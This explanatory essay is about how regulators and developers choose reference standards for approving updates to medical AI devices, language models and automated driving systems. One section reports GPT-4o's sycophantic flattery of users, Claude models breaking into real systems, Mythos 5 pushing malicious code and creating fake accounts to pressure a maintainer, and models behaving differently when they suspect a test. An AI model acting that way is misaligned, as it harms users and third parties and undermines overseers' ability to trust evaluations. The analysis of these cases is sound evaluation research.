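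Neither simple rule was safe in both simulations, but BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in either. A regulator who doesn't know how a manufacturer's proposals will behave therefore has a good reason to use one of these stricter procedures, if the delay it causes is acceptable.

### What caution costs

Two further simulations measured that delay. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same simple model over 40 periods as data accumulated, so most updates were beneficial. In the other, which ran for 20 periods, each proposed update was 4 percentage points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives the approved program's average sensitivity over all periods, which is lower when good updates are delayed.

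| Rule | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Compare with original | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with current | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Approve everything | 92.2% | 79.0% |

Controlling bad approvals lowered average sensitivity by 1.4 to 2.6 points compared with the simple rules. With growing data, most of the loss in sensitivity came from testing at all. Approving everything averaged about 8 points more than either simple rule, because nearly every proposal was good and waiting for evidence only delayed approval. A manufacturer that could be trusted to propose only improvements would need no test, but a regulator cannot know this in advance.

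The final versions hardly differed in sensitivity. Every rule that allowed updates ended at 95% or more with growing data, and at about 80% with large improvements. The paper's text mentions a 4% difference between the final versions under BABR and under comparison with the current version, but its table gives 80.2% for both. The stricter procedures disadvantaged the patients tested before the good updates arrived.

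BABR's larger budget made little difference when data accumulated slowly, because the program rarely improved enough to set a new benchmark. The larger budget helped slightly when improvements were large. Feng and colleagues note that neither procedure can control errors indefinitely without losing much performance. With an infinite window, BAC would use up its error budget and never recover any of it.

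### When the patients change

These four simulations kept the patient population constant. In a fifth, Feng and colleagues made accuracy rise and fall over time and proposed only updates that were worse than the current version on average. BAC still worked when the ranking of versions stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, bad updates looked good at times and BAC approved some of them. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

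The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) combines several approval rules instead of looking for a single best one, because a cautious rule misses good updates when conditions are stable and a quick rule approves bad ones when conditions change. Its method, learning to approve, runs a family of rules with different degrees of optimism and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent patients.

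The program can also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost $\delta$. If $\ell_t$ is the expected loss in period $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the method guarantees

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t\le\delta+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The proof assumes that changes in the population can raise the expected loss of any candidate by only a limited amount from one period to the next. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

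Abstaining serves as a reference here, and it always incurs the same loss. Earlier methods for adapting to change guaranteed only that the program would do nearly as well as the best sequence of proposed updates, which Feng points out could itself be arbitrarily poor. Comparing against a fixed loss avoids this problem, and the constraint stays feasible because the program can always abstain.

The guarantee applies to an average over time, like the budget for experiments in conservative bandits, so good months can make up for a very bad one.

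### What the US Food and Drug Administration recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan and the device together, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

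The previous edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing a newly modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. This combines the two simple rules in Feng and colleagues' simulations, each of which failed where the other worked. If an update fails its acceptance criteria because of a problem with the update itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

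Under the guidance, manufacturers choose the performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests in a plan that the agency then reviews. The guidance does not require them to compare whole outcome distributions. They should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results describe current patients. They should also test the whole device after each change and after all the changes together, because changes that are harmless individually may interact.

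A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. If those changes made the predicate worse, they therefore can't lower the standard for other devices.

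This standard can change only after a formal review. If the FDA clears a manufacturer's new application for a device that already includes changes made under its plan, the modified device can serve as a predicate.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Language model developers also compare updates with the version in use, but they must decide what to measure in open-ended conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

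OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. The update combined several separately developed changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

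Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the current one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

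The rollout began on 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A single update caused the harm, so this was not bio-creep. A stricter statistical test would not have prevented it. Even if the update had first-order dominated its predecessor on user ratings, meaning that its conversations were at least as well liked at every quantile, it could still have been more sycophantic, since people often like agreement. Using the original GPT-4o as the reference instead of the current version would probably not have helped either, because the tests would still have left out sycophancy.

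The A/B test was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained on the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to please users in undesirable ways, that fault will raise its score on a test of whether users are pleased. The expert testers were more useful because their judgement did not depend on those ratings.

OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it cannot measure them precisely, and it has added tests for sycophancy. Each new test of this kind covers an outcome that earlier tests missed, but it makes approval harder, because an update must match its predecessor on that outcome too. The previous version was also useful because OpenAI could put it back into service within a day. A developer who had deleted it would have had to repair the new model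 while people were using it.

### Better than a predecessor that attacked people

OpenAI publishes its safety tests for major launches in documents called system cards. Developers publish separate assessments when a model behaves badly, and several from 2026 compare a model with its successors.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the case involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates".

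The search for these incidents also shows how a predecessor's record can look better than it should. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth. A second search started from about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Developers who use a record of past behaviour as the reference need to search it thoroughly for rare events, because any they miss will be absent from the reference's lower tail.

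A different incident happened in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual safeguards off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

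If engineers score each run only by whether it contained an attack, a successor that attacked in 15% of runs would dominate Mythos 5 but still be unfit to work unsupervised with internet access. The binary score also leaves out how severe the attacks were.

AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

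A simple calculation shows why the attack rate alone cannot settle this. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which a model believes it is being tested, $a_1$ its attack rate in those runs and $a_0$ its attack rate in the others. The overall rate in the test is

$$a=r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0.$$

Suppose a newer model has the same $a_1$ and $a_0$ as its predecessor and differs only in recognising tests in 80% of runs instead of 40%.

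| If the model | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | Older model's rate | Newer model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaves better when it suspects a test | 5% | 35% | 23% | 11% |
| attacks more freely because it thinks nobody is real | 35% | 5% | 17% | 29% |

In the first row, the newer model attacks half as often in the test but would be just as dangerous in real use, where it would have less reason to suspect a test. In the second row, greater awareness of being tested raises the attack rate. If that row described Claude, a falling rate would mean that the newer models had improved by more than the test measured.

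The evidence on Mythos 5 partly supports the second row. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may be an excuse for the attack rather than a cause. Models from other companies gave similar results.

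Comparing models only in runs where neither mentions a test would not fully solve the problem, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated. More realistic tests should also help. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes work on simulating how models would behave if AI companies used them for their own research.

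### Four rules for choosing the reference

In practice, developers need a tolerance when they verify dominance, so the choice of reference determines how far quality can fall. If they could verify exact dominance on an unchanging population, the latest version would be the only reference they needed, because any policy that dominates it also dominates all its predecessors.

Suppose the original program has a sensitivity of 70%, early updates raise it to 80%, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. Each of the next twenty updates lowers sensitivity by as much as the rule allows. The table ignores testing error.

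| Reference | Sensitivity after one of these updates | After twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed original | 69% | 69% |
| Latest version | 79% | 60% |
| Best version so far | 79% | 79% |
| Original and latest | 79% | 69% |

Using the original version as the reference limits the total loss, but a single update can erase all later progress. Using the latest version prevents a sudden loss of recent progress but still allows a slow decline. Using both prevents sudden falls and any fall below 69%, although a slow decline can still erase all the progress in ten updates.

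When performance is a single number, using the best version so far as the reference gives the strongest protection. When whole distributions are compared, there may be no best version. Suppose developers have released one version that earns 4, 6 or 8 points with equal probability and another that earns 1, 6 or 12. Neither dominates the other. To dominate both in the first order, a new version would need to earn at least 4, 6 and 12, while 4, 6 and 9 would be enough for the second order. Each further version that improves one quantile and worsens another can raise the requirement again, until no update can meet it. Developers who pick the best version by its measured results will also overestimate its performance unless they test it again.

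Feng and colleagues' BAC procedure compares each update with every approved version, so it doesn't have to choose between the original and the latest. Their BABR procedure makes a version the benchmark only if it is superior under an exact standard, so versions that involve a trade-off never become the benchmark. Both procedures lowered average performance by a few points in the simulations, but the simulated programs were judged on only two measures. A chatbot judged on 50 measures would rarely match every predecessor on all of them.

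Testing error is a reason to keep an old version in the comparison. Under the latest-version rule, a bad update that passes by luck becomes the standard for the next one. Comparing each update with the original as well gives testers another chance to notice the loss. Requiring an update to pass both comparisons doesn't increase the risk of approving one that is worse than the original, but more good updates fail. If a good update has an 80% chance of passing each comparison, its chance of passing both is between 60% and 80%.

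A changing population is another reason to keep old versions, provided developers can run them on current cases. In the example with younger and older patients, the third version beat the second in year 2, by 65% to 62.5%, but the first version would have scored 70% that year, so a fresh comparison with it would have exposed the decline. Its recorded score of 78% would have been a misleading reference because it came from a different mix of patients. Eventually an old version may stop being a useful standard, for instance if it cannot read the images from a new scanner.

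For most deployed systems, comparing each update with both the original and the latest version is the best starting point, because it limits both sudden and cumulative losses and needs only two comparisons. When a system has improved far beyond its original, developers should replace the original with a stronger version as the reference, as manufacturers can do through a new FDA clearance. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. Replacing the reference lets some losses accumulate again, but much more slowly. If each comparison allows a loss of 1 point, versions approved at two-year reviews could lose 10 points in 20 years, whereas monthly updates compared only with the latest version could lose as much in ten months.

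## Automated driving: which human driver the machine must beat

Because a company's first driverless car has no earlier version to serve as a reference, regulators compare it with human drivers. But drivers differ widely, so "human performance" is too vague a standard for an approval authority to decide whether a particular system passes.

National crash statistics describe the average driver, and they include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An attentive driver is sober and watching the road, but may have only ordinary skill. The phrase "competent and careful" driver in UN rules suggests someone who also anticipates danger and slows down early.

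If impaired or distracted people drive a share $s$ of all miles, the average crash rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{average}}=(1-s)\,\lambda_{\text{attentive}}+s\,\lambda_{\text{impaired}}.$$

Suppose attentive drivers crash twice per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers crash 20 times and drive 5% of all miles. The average is then 2.9. The table compares a driverless fleet that crashes 2.4 times per million miles with three references.

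| Reference | Crashes per million miles | The fleet's crashes, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 2.9 | 17% fewer |
| Attentive driver | 2.0 | 20% more |
| Most careful fifth of attentive drivers | 1.0 | 140% more |

The average driver can also improve while the fleet stays the same. If the police kept every impaired or distracted driver off the road, the average would fall to 2.0 and the fleet would no longer beat it.

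### The two model drivers of Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that drive a car on motorways and may prompt the human driver to take over. It deals with three dangerous situations: another car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower car, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly.

Engineers simulate a model driver in each situation. Crashes that the model avoids count as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid them too. The rest count as unpreventable, and the system only has to make them less severe.

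A system that avoids every crash the model driver avoids will crash no more often than that driver, however common each tested situation is on real roads. If outcomes differ only in whether there was a crash, the system therefore first-order dominates the model driver. Dominance alone is a weaker requirement, because the system could crash where the model driver does not, as long as it avoided an equally common crash elsewhere.

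The regulation offers two model drivers, both of which can brake but not steer. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how each responds when a car cuts in.

In the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), the driver starts to react once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, but only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

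The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and at up to 6 if a crash is imminent.

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, proposed the FSM because the regulation's original models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas defensive drivers slow down gently before an emergency develops. They found that anticipation makes many more crashes preventable, so a model that anticipates is a stricter reference. When they compared four models on real traffic data, the FSM best distinguished preventable situations from unpreventable ones, but the data came from everyday driving, which contains few emergencies.

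### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed these events from recordings made in a US study that monitored more than 3,000 volunteer drivers for up to three years.

In each reconstruction, they removed the driver's braking and kept the car at the speed it had when the braking began. They then had one of the models control the brakes while the other car followed its original path. They also ran every event with no braking.

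| Who controls the brakes | Events without a crash | Braked earlier than the real driver | Braked later | Did not brake | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real driver | 38 | – | – | – | – |
| CCDM | 35 | 7 | 27 | 4 | 0.5 s later |
| FSM | 38 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 s earlier |
| Nobody | 14 | – | – | 38 | – |

The CCDM braked late in 27 events and crashed in three of them. It never braked in four others, which all ended without contact. In three of those four, the other car was speeding up, so the time to collision was still above two seconds when the model was ready to brake.

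In 14 events there would have been no contact even if nobody had braked, so only the other 24 test whether a model can avoid a crash. The CCDM failed to avoid one in three of those 24, or 13%. With so few events, its true failure rate in similar emergencies could plausibly be from 3% to 32%.

The real drivers have a perfect record partly because the sample contains only events in which they avoided a crash. A different driver of equal skill might have crashed in some of them. But this selection probably doesn't explain three crashes in 38 events, because the initial search of the recordings found 685 events, of which only three, or about one in 230, were crashes. The comparison is rough because the 38 events may have been more dangerous than the rest.

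All three of the CCDM's crashes involved a car that moved sideways relatively fast. The model takes the same time to react however fast the other car moves, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, its side is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the CCDM starts to react.

| Other car's sideways speed | Time until it reaches the marking | How far it is over the marking when the CCDM starts braking |
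|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.95 s | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.48 s | 0.68 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.32 s | 1.25 m |

A person would notice that the faster car is moving abruptly and would brake sooner. In the recordings, 63% of the real drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the CCDM did so in only 35% of the events where it braked.

The FSM avoided every crash, but it sometimes reacted to very little. It braked more than two seconds before the real driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

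### What certification against each model would mean

If the CCDM is the reference, a system could crash in three of these events and still pass, even though ordinary drivers avoided all three crashes. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is neither competent nor careful, and that a system certified against it might crash where human drivers would not.

With the FSM as the reference, the system would have to avoid all 38 crashes. Olleja and colleagues worry that this standard may be stricter than what a careful human driver would achieve. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and a second or two later swerves in front of the system. The FSM brakes at the drift and avoids the crash, so the crash counts as preventable. A careful driver might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to stop in time.

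A standard that people can't meet may still be suitable for a machine. This one is feasible, because engineers could install the FSM itself as the controller. But the FSM also brakes when it doesn't need to, which annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind. The regulation's crash test doesn't account for these effects, and neither do the replays, which contained only two cars. Of the two models, the FSM is the safer reference for avoiding cut-in crashes, but regulators who use it should also limit how often a system brakes unnecessarily.

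The replays cannot show how much stricter the FSM is than a person, because the real drivers also avoided all 38 crashes. Measuring this would require replaying crashes that careful people failed to avoid. The study also covered only cut-ins, one of the regulation's three situations, and left out injuries.

The sample also overrepresented young drivers, who tend to notice hazards more slowly. Two-thirds of the sample was under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. But the researchers excluded events involving distraction, so the comparison was with attentive drivers rather than average ones.

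### A model of an attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, developed a reference driver called NIEON. The name stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict, so the model leaves out the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate.

As Olleja and colleagues describe it, NIEON treats a driver's response as a change of belief. The driver expects the car in the next lane to stay there and reacts when its movement contradicts that expectation. In principle, such a model can respond sooner to an abrupt swerve than to a slow drift, which the CCDM cannot do. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future benchmarks but did not run NIEON on their 38 events.

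Comparing a system with an attentive-driver model tests how the system responds once a conflict has begun. A system could match the model in every conflict and still crash more often than attentive people do, if its speed or position on the road got it into more conflicts. Crash rates per mile would reveal this, because they depend on how often conflicts occur as well as how the system responds to them.

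### European Union rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and uses more than one human reference. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition does not exclude drunk or distracted drivers. But when manufacturers set their detailed targets, they must consider any available data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", along with accident data and the state of the technology.

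Manufacturers must show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A shuttle that halved collisions with cars but doubled collisions with cyclists might pass the overall test but would fail the one for cyclists. A shuttle that passed in every scenario would still be no riskier than a human driver if traffic changed, for example if cycling became more common. Both tests compare levels of risk, so neither requires dominance over the whole range of outcomes.

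For some emergencies, the regulation replaces the human driver with a formula. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

at the moment the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. Here $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the maximum braking, $\rho$ the reaction time and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, $\beta$ is 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

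The next table compares the formula with the CCDM, using the same lane and car widths as before. Each entry is the shortest time to collision, in seconds, at which the formula requires the vehicle to avoid the crash or the CCDM can avoid it. A lower number means a stricter standard.

| Speed difference | EU rule, passengers belted | EU rule, passengers standing | CCDM, other car moving sideways at 1 m/s | CCDM, at 1.5 m/s |
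|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With belted passengers, the rule is stricter than the CCDM in every row, mainly because it assumes a machine reacts in a tenth of a second. With standing passengers, it is generally more lenient, because it assumes much gentler braking, to avoid throwing them to the floor. A human bus driver has to brake gently for the same reason, so a model of a car driver would be the wrong reference for a bus.

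An amendment by the European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), drops the comparison with a human driver for collisions during automated parking. A car that parks itself must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. This standard may be achievable because the car travels at no more than 30 kilometres per hour and can usually stop.

### Comparing crash rates on the road

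The 2022 regulation suggests an overall risk target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this target, its operators would need about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 600 million miles.

Early published comparisons covered much shorter distances. Olleja and colleagues cite one from 2023 that compared Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. Driving that distance at 20 miles per hour takes 355,000 hours. In that time, a fleet that exactly met the EU target would cause about 0.04 deaths on average, so even a record with no deaths would be consistent with a death rate 84 times the target. Comparisons of this size therefore have to rely on more common, less serious crashes.

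Comparisons of minor crash rates can depend on who reports the crashes. People often don't report a scraped bumper, but a driverless car's sensors can record every contact. Suppose people report half of their minor crashes, and their recorded rate is 4 per million miles. Their true rate is then 8. A fleet that reports all of its crashes and has a rate of 6 would appear to crash 50% more often than people, when it actually crashes 25% less often. The type of road also affects the comparison, so a taxi fleet that works only in cities needs a benchmark from city streets.

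A lower crash rate is enough for dominance only if all crashes are equally bad. Otherwise the fleet must do no worse than the human driver at any level of severity, and it will take longest to tell whether this is true for fatal crashes.

Engineers can get more data by measuring what tends to precede a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers can measure this distance on every mile of driving, so they could compare a fleet's whole distribution of gaps, including the shortest, with that of human drivers. But a short gap is only a warning sign, and a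 system that always kept its distance from other cars could still hit a pedestrian.

### The new UN regulation

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It applies to city streets as well as motorways, and to vehicles with no driver. It requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

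The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

Regulation 157 specifies which model drivers engineers can use, whereas the new regulation leaves more to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the new regulation explained in March that it relies less on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after release.

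The accompanying guidance is still a draft, which the forum could adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). One proposal for its wording, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, taking national differences into account. They could use a model driver, an approach based on driving behaviour or a combination, and no approach would be presumed better. If they use data on a population of drivers, they would have to select and process it appropriately.

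This flexibility makes sense because Regulation 157 named a specific model that turned out to brake later than ordinary drivers, and the new regulation covers far more situations than anyone has modelled. But a manufacturer free to choose the reference may pick one that its system already beats. For example, the manufacturer of the fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles could choose the average driver, which that fleet beats. Approval authorities can ask manufacturers to fix the reference in advance and to report results for an attentive driver alongside any comparison with the average.
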